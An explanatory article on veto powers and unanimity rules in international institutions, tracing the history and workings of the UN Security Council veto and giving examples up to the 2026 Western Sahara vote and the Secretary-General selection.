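# Unanimity rules and great-power vetoes in international institutions

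## What is a veto, and which international bodies have one?

A veto is the power of one member of a body to stop a decision by voting against it, whatever the other members want. In the United Nations Security Council, the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each have a veto. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, every government has one on certain subjects, including foreign policy and taxation. NATO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally act only when no member objects. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the United States has a large enough share of the votes to block the most important decisions by itself. Many other organisations decide by majority. Governments choose among these rules each time they set up a new body, as they have begun to do for artificial intelligence.

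### One proposal under five rules

A hypothetical body of fifteen states votes on a proposal to send observers to a disputed border. Twelve vote in favour, two abstain and one votes against.

Under a simple majority the proposal needs more than half of the members, which here means eight, and it passes easily.

A qualified majority is a threshold above one half. The EU's normal version requires votes in favour from at least 55% of the states, which must together contain at least 65% of the population. In a body of fifteen, 55% means nine states, so twelve votes in favour would meet the first requirement. Those twelve could still fall short of 65% of the population if the other three states were very large, but under the EU's rule it takes at least four states to block a law, so no single state has a veto, however populous it is. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* gives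 the example of 24 states that pass a law against three, even though the 24 hold less than 65% of the population.

Under a unanimity rule, a decision passes only if no member entitled to vote opposes it, so every voting member holds a veto. Observers have no vote and cannot block a decision.

Consensus means adoption without a vote when no member present formally objects. The chair asks whether anyone objects. If a state does, the proposal fails, just as it would under unanimity, so in practice an objection works as a veto. If the dissenting state complains only in private, or is absent from the meeting, the proposal passes.

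A great-power veto belongs to a few named powerful states, not to the other members. Suppose that five of a body's fifteen members have a veto and that a proposal also needs nine votes in favour, as in the Security Council. If a proposal to send observers gets the nine votes it needs and one vote against, the observers go if the vote against came from one of the ten ordinary members. They do not go if it came from one of the five, even if all fourteen other members voted in favour.

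How much the opponent gains by its vote depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if the body makes no decision. So far the default has been that no observers go. Suppose instead that they are already at the border, under a mandate that expires on 30 June unless the fifteen states renew it. A single vote against renewal then sends them home. If the mandate were open-ended and the observers stayed until the states voted to withdraw them, a single vote against withdrawal would keep them there. A veto preserves the default, so the people who write an expiry date into a mandate determine much of what a later veto can do.

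The two abstentions in the example made no difference, but under some rules abstentions can. When the EU Council decides by qualified majority, an abstention counts as a vote against. When the Council decides by unanimity, an abstention does not block the decision, under Article 238(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (available on the legal database EUR-Lex). A government that dislikes a foreign-policy decision can therefore abstain and let the others adopt it.

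The Security Council arrived at a similar practice, although Article 27 of the UN Charter appears to require all five permanent members to vote in favour. It calls for nine affirmative votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". The United Nations' *Voting System* explains that a permanent member with doubts about a resolution may abstain, and the resolution passes if it still gets nine votes. Resolution 2504 of 2020 passed with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining. According to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on the Council's procedure, this had last happened in 1973. An abstention by one of the ten members without a veto leaves the sponsors one vote further from nine.

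### From unanimity to majorities

Unanimity was the traditional rule among sovereign states. *Unanimous Consent in International Organization* (1928) traces the reasoning: if sovereignty means that nobody may limit a state against its will, other states cannot bind it by outvoting it. In 1922, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes told a conference on Central American affairs that unanimity followed from the status of states in international law.

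There is also a more practical argument for unanimity that does not depend on any doctrine of sovereignty. A national parliament can outvote a minority because courts and police enforce its laws, but international organisations mostly lack such enforcement. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* presents a mathematical model in which nobody can force a country to follow the collective decision. In the model, unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions.

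States first departed from unanimity in the nineteenth century, in the technical unions they created to run shared services such as international post. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, an informal literature review, gives several reasons. Unanimity was impractical for that kind of work, and the unions' powers were so narrow that a state could accept losing a vote. The delegates also tended to be technical experts, who accepted majority decisions more readily than diplomats did.

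The Universal Postal Union shows how carefully states limited these early majority votes. An early version of its convention required unanimity for new articles and for changes to the central ones, two-thirds for changes to most of the others, and a bare majority for most questions of interpretation. Changing the article that set these thresholds also required unanimity, so any member could block an attempt to remove its veto.

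The League of Nations, created by the victors of the First World War in 1919, went back to unanimity for its main business. Its Council gave one vote each to the chief victorious powers and four other states, at first Belgium, Brazil, Greece and Spain. Article 5 of the founding treaty, reproduced in UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations*, required the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, so Greece could block a decision just as France could.

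The rule had exceptions. A majority could decide matters of procedure, including the appointment of committees of inquiry, and *Unanimous Consent in International Organization* lists thirteen kinds of business on which the Council accepted majorities, from the administration of the Saar to the resettlement of Greek refugees. The most important exception concerned disputes between members. Under Article 15 the Council could report on a dispute that threatened to end in a rupture, and the votes of the parties did not count towards unanimity. If all the other Council members agreed on the report, every state in the League undertook not to go to war with a party that complied with it. If even one of them dissented, that undertaking no longer applied, and under the treaty League members kept the right to take whatever action they considered necessary "for the maintenance of right and justice",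 which could include war after a waiting period of three months.

### Today's main types

Voting rules also varied after 1945. According to Forethought's review, about 45% of post-war intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35% used unanimity and 20% used weighted voting, which gives some members more votes than others. Small organisations and security organisations chose unanimity more often. These percentages count one rule per organisation, but many bodies use different rules for different subjects, which is why the EU Council has two rows in the table.

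| Body | Members | Rule | Who can block alone | Effect of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, substantive decisions | 15 | Nine votes in favour, and no permanent member against | Each of the five permanent members | A permanent member's abstention does not block |
| EU Council, most legislation | 27 | Qualified majority: 55% of states with 65% of the population | No one | Same as a vote against |
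| EU Council, sensitive subjects | 27 | Unanimity | Every member | Does not block |
| NATO | 32 | Consensus | Every member | No vote takes place; silence counts as consent |
| WTO | 166 | Consensus, with voting as a fallback | Every member present | Silence or absence does not block |
| IMF, largest decisions | 191 | 85% of total voting power | The United States | Same as a vote against |

AMUN's *Understanding the Security Council Veto*, a guide for students who simulate UN meetings, points out that the word "veto" does not appear in the UN Charter. The power comes entirely from the phrase requiring the concurring votes of the five permanent members, which the drafters justified by those countries' key roles in founding the organisation. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, which pass with any nine of the fifteen votes.

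In the EU, qualified majority is the normal voting rule and unanimity is the exception. About 80% of legislative work is decided by qualified majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *How does the Council vote?*. Proposals that come from neither the European Commission, the EU's executive, nor the EU's foreign-policy chief need a higher threshold of 72% of the states, or 20 of the 27. Procedural questions need only a simple majority of 14 states.

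NATO decides by consensus. FOI (2024), the Swedish Defence Research Agency, notes that the 1949 treaty, with limited exceptions, does not specify how the allies are to decide, and that they developed consensus as a practice. One exception is the admission of new members, for which the treaty requires unanimous consent, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO's decision process has an Achilles' heel*. NATO (2023) describes consensus as the sole basis for its decisions since its foundation, at every level from the main council to the smallest committee. Much of this decision-making is done in writing through the "silence procedure", in which a proposal circulates with a deadline and stands unless someone objects in time, so an ally can let a measure through without declaring support for it.

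Under the WTO's founding agreement, a body decides by consensus if no member present at the meeting "formally objects to the proposed decision", a definition quoted in *Implementation of Consensus in MC14 Preparations* (2026) by South Centre, a think tank of developing countries. The agreement also allows a vote when consensus fails, but *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) notes that consensus dominates in practice. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making* describes recent cases in which a handful of members blocked what a much larger group had asked for. WTO members were debating changes to the rule in mid-2026, when South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) sorted their proposals by how far each would alter it.

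The IMF differs because its members do not have equal votes. Each member's voting power depends on its quota, a financial contribution that broadly reflects the size of its economy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2022), a simple majority of the weighted votes decides loans and most policy. More important decisions need 70% or 85% of the total. The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) lists changes to quotas, sales of gold, the expulsion of a member and amendments to the Fund's founding articles among the decisions that require 85%. Amendments also need the support of three-fifths of the members.

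The United States has about 16% of the votes, according to a Reuters report by Lawder and Shalal. Without them, all the other members together reach only about 84%, one point short of the 85% threshold. The threshold is a share of all votes, not just those cast, so an American abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The United States cannot block a decision alone at the 70% threshold. Any group of members with more than 15% of the votes can also block a decision at the 85% threshold, but no other country has that share by itself.

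A country can lose this kind of veto simply because its share shrinks. Boston University researchers calculate that if the IMF applied its current quota formula strictly to all existing quotas, the American share would drop to 13.99% and China's would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%. Both would then be below 15%, so no country would hold a veto. The researchers call the idea a non-starter, and any such change would need 85% of the votes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), successive US governments have accepted a smaller share over the years so that new members could join, while protecting their veto over major decisions.

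Defenders of unanimity rules and great-power vetoes argue that a veto protects its holder from domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used. *To Protect the Pledge* argues that each NATO ally can safeguard its own sovereignty because it can stop any significant policy. The argument is simplest when every member has a veto. If only a few members have one, the others may have more to fear from those few than from a majority.

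Critics have charged that vetoes paralyse international bodies since at least the time of the League. *The Future of the Covenant*, a pamphlet of the period, answered them by pointing to the rule that kept the parties to a dispute from blocking the Council's recommendations. Both the charge and the answer may be correct. *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) finds every major voting system unsatisfactory, and attributes this less to the great powers than to the difficulty of designing a system that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. Whether a particular veto is worth having depends on what it has prevented and who would have been harmed if the decision had gone through.

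## Why do five states have a veto in the Security Council, and how does it work?

The veto was one of the conditions the great powers set for founding the United Nations. In the autumn of 1944, American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington to plan a successor to the League. They agreed on a Security Council with five permanent members but not on how it would vote. The hardest question was whether a great power could vote on a dispute it was involved in.

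On 5 December 1944 President Roosevelt sent Stalin and Churchill a voting compromise, which appears in the American record reproduced in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*. The three leaders adopted it at Yalta in February 1945, and it became known as the Yalta formula. Under the text in The National Archives' *Yalta Conference*, each Council member had one vote, and any seven members could decide a procedural matter. Every other decision needed seven votes, including those of all the permanent members. A party to a dispute had to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement. A permanent member accused of aggression could therefore veto sanctions or force against itself. Stalin had refused to give way on that point, according to Time's *The Yalta Conference's Implications for the Future*.

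### The fight at San Francisco

Fifty governments met in San Francisco from April to June 1945 to write the Charter, and the smaller ones criticised the formula. Some argued that it violated the equality of sovereign states. Others warned that naming the permanent members in the Charter would stop the organisation adapting as power shifted between countries. *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, says this second objection still resonates.

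Delegates also disagreed about what the formula meant. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a secret cable home from Australia's two chief delegates, reports that New Zealand asked the four sponsoring governments (China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States) to explain exactly which decisions a veto could block. Only the British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, answered. His personal opinion was that a permanent member could not veto a Council investigation of a dispute.

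A subcommittee then put written questions to the sponsors, who replied on 7 June with a joint statement that France later supported. Official News Service's *Voting Procedure* carried the text to newspaper readers that week. The sponsors conceded that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute, but they contradicted Cadogan on investigations. They argued that an investigation could lead to enforcement, because if the Council investigated, called on the parties to settle and then made recommendations, it might have to act when the parties ignored it. The permanent members therefore wanted a veto from the first step that could lead to enforcement.

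Australia proposed removing the veto from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes but keeping it for decisions on sanctions and military force. The committee rejected the amendment.

Senator Tom Connally of the US delegation had told the smaller states that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they could also say, "We tore up the Charter!" He then tore up his copy of the draft. Delegates had reason to take him seriously, because he chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Senate had kept the United States out of the League. They never found out whether the United States or the Soviet Union would have rejected a Charter with Australia's narrower veto.

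### The sponsors' two reasons

The great powers' first argument was that the organisation could not work without them and they would not join without a veto. The League of Nations had faltered without the United States. This argument explains why the smaller states gave in, but it rests on the great powers' bargaining strength, so it would have equally supported any other privilege they insisted on.

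The second reason was that the Council would be able to order the use of force, and the permanent members expected to supply much of the military strength. They said in their joint statement that they could not be expected to take on a duty to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred".

This reason is strongest for enforcement and weaker for recommendations, which oblige nobody to fight. The argument about a chain of events was meant to justify a veto over recommendations too, but a permanent member that let an investigation go ahead could still veto any later proposal to use force. The second reason has also become somewhat weaker since 1945. The Charter called for states to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal, but no state ever has, so the Council relies on states to volunteer troops. The original concern still applies to sanctions, which the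 Council can require every UN member to impose.

The sponsors also answered the charge of privilege by pointing out that the League's unanimity rule let every Council member block a decision, whereas their own rule gave that power to only five. Those five could not act alone, because a decision needed seven votes, including at least two from the six elected members. Five elected members could therefore block any decision by voting together against it.

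### Article 27, step by step

The Yalta formula became Article 27 of the Charter. In 1965 an amendment enlarged the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raised the number of votes needed for a decision from seven to nine, but the voting rule otherwise stayed the same.

The article's first paragraph gives each member one vote, and its second covers procedural matters. The third requires nine votes in favour and the permanent members' concurrence for all other decisions. It also keeps the Yalta rule that parties to a dispute must abstain, which members now rarely observe.

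If all five permanent members vote in favour, a resolution also needs the votes of four of the ten elected members. Each abstention by a permanent member raises that number by one, so if two abstain, the resolution needs six elected members. Seven elected members can defeat any proposal by withholding their votes, even if all five permanent members support it. Diplomats sometimes call this collective power the "sixth veto".

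Since the Council's first years, its practice has been not to treat a permanent member's abstention as a veto. An annex to a United Nations survey of that period lists cases in which permanent members abstained when they were not required to.

It was also unclear whether a permanent member could block a decision by staying away. A US State Department memorandum of April 1946 argued that a permanent member could block a decision only if it was present and registered its disagreement. In June 1950 the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council over who should hold China's seat, and the Council recommended military help for South Korea without him. The Soviet Union called the decision illegal, but its delegate returned that August and it did not try a long boycott again.

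In its 1971 Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice found that a permanent member's voluntary abstention does not block a Security Council resolution. The Council had asked for an advisory opinion on the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, had abstained on it. The Court rejected this argument on the basis of established practice. Over a long period, Council presidents and members had consistently treated voluntary abstention as no obstacle to a resolution, including after the 1965 amendment, and UN members in general had accepted this.

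### Procedural matters and the double veto

No state can veto a procedural decision, so it can matter a great deal whether a question counts as procedural. The joint statement gave as examples adopting rules of procedure, setting up subsidiary bodies and inviting states to take part in a discussion. A US State Department paper on the Council's voting also lists choosing the times and places of meetings. In January 2022 Russia voted against holding a public meeting on its troop build-up near Ukraine, but the meeting went ahead because the question was procedural and ten members voted in favour.

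The joint statement also covered disagreements over whether a proposal was procedural or substantive. It required the Council to treat this preliminary question as substantive, so a permanent member could use a "double veto", first blocking a decision to call the proposal procedural and then vetoing the proposal itself. The Soviet Union did this in May 1948 to stop the Council from creating a subcommittee to hear evidence about the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia.

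An unlimited double veto would let a permanent member turn any procedural question into a substantive one. The Council limited it through the powers of its president, an office that rotates monthly among the members. In September 1950 the Nationalist government in Taiwan, which then held China's seat, tried to block an invitation to the communist government in Beijing. The British president ruled that the invitation was procedural despite China's vote. Under the Council's rules a president's ruling stands unless the members overrule it, so China needed seven votes to block the invitation, and it did not get them. Later practice settled how to classify most routine business, and the double veto fell out of use, although no amendment has abolished it.

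### Vetoes that never reach a vote

A permanent member often does not need to cast its veto, because the sponsors of a draft resolution may drop or rewrite it if the member tells them it will vote against it. Security Council Report calls this the "hidden" or "pocket" veto, and lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases in which an explicit or implied threat prevented meaningful action on atrocities.

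Published tallies, which stood at 320 vetoes by the end of 2025, omit these cases. Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2024) explains why such cases are hard to trace. A written record exists only if the sponsors circulate their draft as a Council document, and they mostly do that when they expect it to pass. Even when somebody remembers a threat, the state concerned may deny having made it. A text sponsors weakened to avoid a veto appears in the records as a success.

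Counting recorded vetoes can also overstate the veto's effect, because some of the blocked drafts had no chance of becoming decisions. Sponsors occasionally force a vote on a draft they know will fail, to show support for a cause or to make a permanent member oppose it in public. Overall, though, the count underestimates how much the veto prevents, by an unknown amount, because it misses every proposal that sponsors dropped or weakened beforehand under threat of a veto.

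The Council's 2025 resolution on Western Sahara may be an example. Morocco controls most of this former Spanish colony, and the Polisario Front, which represents the indigenous Sahrawi people, wants independence. In 1991 the Council sent a mission, MINURSO, to monitor a ceasefire and organise a referendum on the territory's future. The referendum never took place because the parties could not agree on who was entitled to vote. The Council kept renewing the mission's mandate.

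The United States is the "penholder" on Western Sahara, meaning it drafts the resolutions. Its 2025 text made a Moroccan plan for autonomy the basis for negotiations, according to Security Council Report's *Western Sahara* (2025). *Russia reveals*, an article on the advocacy site No te olvides del Sahara Occidental, cites a Spanish law professor who concluded that Russia would have vetoed the resolution if it had called the plan the only solution. The Russian delegate was less definite, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Western Sahara* (2025). He said that a recent willingness to compromise had made the positive result possible and that Russia had "decided not to block" the renewal. If Russia did threaten a veto, the threat changed the resolution but would not appear in any count of vetoes.

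### Western Sahara, 30 October 2026

That resolution extended the mandate to 31 October 2026. A day before it ran out, the Council voted on two competing drafts.

The American draft went much further than the previous year's text. According to the Associated Press report *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026), it described autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the only feasible solution, and would have closed the peacekeeping mission on 30 April 2027 and replaced it with a political mission that no longer prepared for a referendum. According to Western Sahara Resource Watch's *US and Russia veto competing Western Sahara resolutions, leaving MINURSO’s future uncertain*, the draft would instead have renamed the mission and extended it to October 2027. By either account, the peacekeepers would have stayed for at least another six months. The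 Russian draft would have renewed the existing mandate for a year.

| Draft | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Not voting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US draft, 31 October 2025 | 11 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Adopted |
| US draft, 30 October 2026 | 11 | 1 (Russia) | 3 | 0 | Vetoed |
| Russian draft, 30 October 2026 | 3 | 1 (United States) | 11 | 0 | Fewer than nine votes |

Both American drafts won 11 votes. In 2025, China, Pakistan and Russia abstained and Algeria did not take part, according to the United Nations' *With 11 Members Voting in Favour, 3 Abstaining, Security Council Adopts Resolution* (2025). In 2026, China, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to *俄美互投反对票 安理会未能延长西撒特派团任期* (Shang, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The 2026 draft failed because Russia voted against it. If Russia had abstained again, the draft would have passed with two more votes than it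 needed.

The Russian draft failed the other test, which requires nine votes in favor. It received three, Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026) reports. The American vote against it does not count as a veto, although Western Sahara Resource Watch calls it one, because the draft would have failed even if the United States had abstained. The eleven abstentions had the same effect as votes against, but spared those members from openly opposing the renewal of a peacekeeping mission.

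The votes cannot show how many of the eleven would have supported a plain renewal if they had thought it could pass. The United States opposed the draft and could have vetoed it even with nine votes in favour, so the others had little to gain by offending the United States. Some may also have disliked the text. An expected veto can reduce support for a proposal in this way even if no one casts it.

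At least twelve of the fifteen members, the eleven that backed the American draft and Russia, voted that afternoon for one text or another that would have kept the peacekeepers in place past October, but the mandate still expired. The UN chief confirmed on 1 November that the mission would close (Reuters, *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years*, 2026). Within days, the mission was preparing to send staff home and shut a dozen facilities (Associated Press, *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires*, 2026).

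The American ambassador said that Russia's veto had prevented historic steps towards ending the conflict, while his Russian counterpart blamed the mission's end on those who had opposed a simple renewal. The Polisario Front thanked Russia for its veto. Morocco's royal palace declared the UN political process suspended and said the Council should drop the conflict from its agenda.

Because the mandate had an expiry date, Russia could stop the Council from endorsing Moroccan sovereignty, but it could not save the mission without nine votes and American acquiescence. If the mandate had been open-ended, Russia's veto would have left MINURSO in place with its referendum mandate intact, which was close to what Russia was asking for. Russia would not have needed to propose its own draft, and the United States would have needed Russia's consent to change anything.

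## What has the Security Council veto stopped, and has it kept the peace between great powers?

By the end of 2025, the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes, blocking 264 draft resolutions and amendments, according to Security Council Report. The vetoes outnumber the blocked proposals because two or three members sometimes veto the same text.

At least three more drafts failed in 2026. China and Russia had jointly vetoed one by 7 April, judging by the totals in SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a tally on the companion website to a handbook of Council procedure. On 17 September they vetoed the renewal of a panel monitoring sanctions on Iran, according to *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Lederer, 2026). Russia vetoed the American draft on Western Sahara on 30 October. These bring the total to at least 325 vetoes on 267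 proposals.

| Permanent member | Vetoes to end of 2025 | Vetoes to early December 2026 (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union / Russia | 155 | 158 |
| United States | 94 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 30 |
| China | 21 | 23 |
| France | 18 | 18 |
| Not officially attributed | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 320 | 325 |

Published tallies differ because they use different counting rules. The two unattributed vetoes date from private meetings in 1953 and 1996 on the choice of a Secretary-General. Security Council Report counts them and SCProcedure does not, so SCProcedure's total was also 320 in April 2026, after one more joint veto. *Security Council*, the list kept by the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library, omits three amendments that the United States and Russia blocked in 2023 and 2025. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) normally leaves out votes against drafts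 that had too little support to pass anyway.

Sources differ most on Soviet vetoes. Security Council Report counts 96 during the Cold War, including 37 against applications for UN membership. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, count 51 against membership applications. SCProcedure's itemised list, *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments cast in formal Security Council* (2025), has 114 vetoes under the Soviet Union's name, so the figure of 96 is probably too low.

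Vetoes have become more frequent. Permanent members cast 36 vetoes from 1990 to 2014, about 1.4 a year, and 47 from 2015 to 2024, or 4.7 a year. Excluding membership applications and the choice of Secretary-General, vetoes blocked about three proposals a year during the Cold War (1946 to 1989), about one a year from 1990 to 2014, and 3.6 a year from 2015 to 2024.

Some of this increase may come from members disagreeing more openly. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Vetoes, insufficient votes and competing drafts reveal an increasingly divided Security Council*, write that some members are now less willing to hide the Council's divisions from the public. If sponsors now force a vote on drafts they would once have dropped after a private veto threat, the number of vetoes rises even though the permanent members are blocking no more than before.

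### What the vetoes blocked

Many of the early Soviet vetoes kept countries out of the UN. The Soviet Union believed Western states were unfairly excluding the socialist governments of Eastern Europe, so it blocked applicants such as Austria, Ireland, Italy and Japan. It vetoed Japan's application once in 1952 and twice in three days in December 1955. The UN admitted sixteen other states that month in a package deal, and Japan joined a year later. These vetoes delayed the applicants' membership by years, but they did not stop the Council from acting to end a war.

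The United States cast its first veto in March 1970. In the UN's early years, it could usually defeat a draft by persuading friendly members to withhold their votes. It lost that advantage as colonies became independent and joined the UN, and since 1970 it has used the veto more than any other permanent member.

Britain cast 24 of its 30 vetoes, and France 10 of its 18, on drafts about southern Africa. Britain vetoed seven drafts on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where a white minority government had declared independence. Between 1974 and 1981, Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. All three had strong economic ties with South Africa, and they often argued that punishing its government would delay the end of apartheid.

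The Council still imposed an arms embargo on Southern Rhodesia in 1966 and broad economic sanctions in 1968. In 1977, vetoes by the three Western powers limited what the Council did about South Africa but did not stop it from acting. They vetoed three drafts on 31 October, and four days later they let the Council impose a mandatory arms embargo.

The United States has used its veto most often to protect Israel. Since October 2023 it has blocked six drafts and one amendment on the war in Gaza. The draft it vetoed in September 2025 demanded an immediate, unconditional and permanent ceasefire as famine spread in the territory, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2025). All fourteen other members voted for it. Russia and China also vetoed two American drafts on the war, in October 2023 and March 2024.

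It is hard to estimate how many lives a ceasefire resolution would have saved. In March 2024 the United States abstained and the Council demanded a ceasefire for the month of Ramadan, but the fighting continued. A resolution with American support might have had more effect, since the United States supplied Israel with weapons, but that support would have required a change in American policy as well as the absence of a veto.

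Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since the civil war there began in 2011, and China joined in ten of those vetoes. By August 2015 the war had killed more than 250,000 people. Some of the drafts condemned the government or threatened it with sanctions, and the practical effect of blocking them is uncertain for the same reason as in Gaza. The vetoes on humanitarian aid had more direct consequences.

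From 2014 the Council let UN agencies bring aid into Syria from neighbouring countries without the Syrian government's consent, but each authorisation had an expiry date. In December 2019 China and Russia vetoed a renewal that thirteen members supported. Three weeks later, with the authorisation about to lapse, the Council adopted Resolution 2504, which cut the number of border crossings from four to two. After two more joint vetoes in July 2020, the Council cut them to one. Russia vetoed another renewal in July 2023 and the authorisation ended, so the UN needed the government's permission to use the crossing. Expiry suited Russia, so it could demand concessions before each deadline.

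Russia has also vetoed four drafts and two amendments on Ukraine. The drafts concerned the 2014 referendum in Crimea, a tribunal for the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, the full-scale invasion of February 2022 and Russia's annexation of Ukrainian territory that September. In the votes on the invasion and the annexations, Russia used its veto to block condemnation of its own conduct. The Soviet Union had done the same over Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1980, and the United States over Grenada in 1983. Britain and France last cast vetoes in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking criticism of its invasion of Panama.

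### How a veto protects an ally

A state without a veto can get the same protection if a permanent member vetoes resolutions on its behalf. In August 1971 India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union. That December it went to war with Pakistan and invaded East Pakistan, where the Pakistani army had killed vast numbers of Bengali civilians. The Soviet Union vetoed three draft resolutions within ten days, including calls for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of troops. The Pakistani forces in the east surrendered on 16 December, and the territory became Bangladesh.

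An early ceasefire might have saved soldiers' lives, but it could also have left the Pakistani army in control of the people it had been killing. The Soviet Union was helping an ally, but its vetoes may still have done some good. The People's Republic of China, a partner of Pakistan, cast its first veto in August 1972 to keep Bangladesh out of the UN.

An ally of a permanent member cannot count on its veto, because the member decides each time whether to use it. In December 2016 the United States abstained on a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, and the resolution passed with fourteen votes. This choice gives the permanent member influence over its ally, so a veto that may shield a small state from domination by a Council majority can also leave it more exposed to domination by its protector.

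China has cast all 18 of its vetoes since 2007 together with Russia. The second veto has no legal effect, but it lets the two governments share the political backlash. When they vetoed the Iran draft in September 2026, Western envoys accused both of shielding Iran, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia also casts some vetoes alone, and China often abstains on those votes.

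Members casting vetoes have often been isolated. SCProcedure's list shows that vetoes blocked 61 drafts and amendments from 2000 to September 2025. More than a third had at least thirteen votes in favour. Eight had the support of all fourteen other members, and the United States blocked six of these.

### The 2026 choice of a Secretary-General

The veto also applies when the Council chooses a candidate for Secretary-General, the head of the UN. The Council recommends one person, whom the General Assembly then appoints. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and in early December the Council had still not agreed on a successor.

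The Council uses secret straw polls to test support before a formal vote. Members mark each candidate "encourage" or "discourage", and the permanent members' ballots are red so that everyone can see whether a veto is likely. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives these results for four of the candidates in the tenth poll, on 30 November:

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | "Discourage" votes from permanent members |
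|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Of these four, only Grynspan had the nine votes she would need if no member had a veto. The other three had too few supporters and also faced opposition from at least one permanent member. Two permanent members opposed Grynspan, though the ballots do not show which two. If the Council never holds a formal vote on her, their opposition will not appear in any tally of vetoes.

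The UN Charter does not state what happens if the Security Council cannot agree on a new Secretary-General, as Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*. Some diplomats expect one of the current under-secretaries-general to act as a caretaker. A permanent member that minds a caretaker less than the others do can hold out for longer.

The Council sometimes agrees on another candidate soon after a veto. In November 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali as Secretary-General, though all the other members supported him. The Council agreed on Kofi Annan less than a month later.

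### Two arguments for the veto

In a General Assembly debate in April 2024, a Russian diplomat defended the veto as "the cornerstone" of the UN, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Security Council’s rising veto use* (2024). Defenders mainly argue that the veto keeps the great powers inside the organisation and helps prevent them from fighting one another.

The history of the League of Nations gives some support to the argument about membership. In February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a report rejecting Japan's claims in Manchuria, under a procedure that disregarded the votes of the parties to a dispute. Japan lost by 42 votes to 1 and announced its withdrawal the following month. But great powers also left for reasons other than losing a vote. Germany withdrew later that year over disarmament.

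No permanent member has left the UN. An essay in E-International Relations quotes the scholars Davies and Bellamy, who find it hard to imagine the UN surviving the Cold War without the veto. The essay argues that the veto left the UN powerless on the major questions of that period. Both claims could be true, because the great powers had less reason to leave an organisation that could not act against them.

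The argument that the veto has kept the peace starts from the Council's power to authorise force. Without a veto, a majority could authorise an attack on a great power or one of its close allies. The great power would probably fight back, and a local conflict could then become a war between nuclear-armed states. A great power can block that decision with a veto, and by threatening one it can show the other members how strongly it objects. But this can explain the absence of war only if, on some occasions, a majority would otherwise have chosen to fight.

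### Korea, Suez and Hungary

The Korean War is the closest thing to a test of what happens when the Council backs a war that a great power opposes. The Council backed military help for South Korea in 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings and so did not use its veto. American-led forces under the UN flag advanced into North Korea that autumn. China sent in hundreds of thousands of troops, who fought American soldiers until 1953, and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones.

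The Council's decision probably did not cause that fighting. President Truman had ordered American air and naval forces to support South Korea hours before the Council recommended help, so a Soviet veto would probably not have kept the United States out. The advance that brought China into the war followed a General Assembly resolution in October, which no veto could have stopped. The communist government in Beijing had no seat on the Council, so it did not have the protection that the veto's defenders have in mind.

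In the autumn of 1956, permanent members used their vetoes in two crises, over Suez and Hungary. On 29 October Israel invaded Egypt under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal. The next day Britain and France vetoed two draft resolutions on the crisis, including an American one calling on Israel to withdraw. On 4 November the Soviet Union vetoed a draft calling on it to withdraw its troops from Hungary, where they were crushing an uprising.

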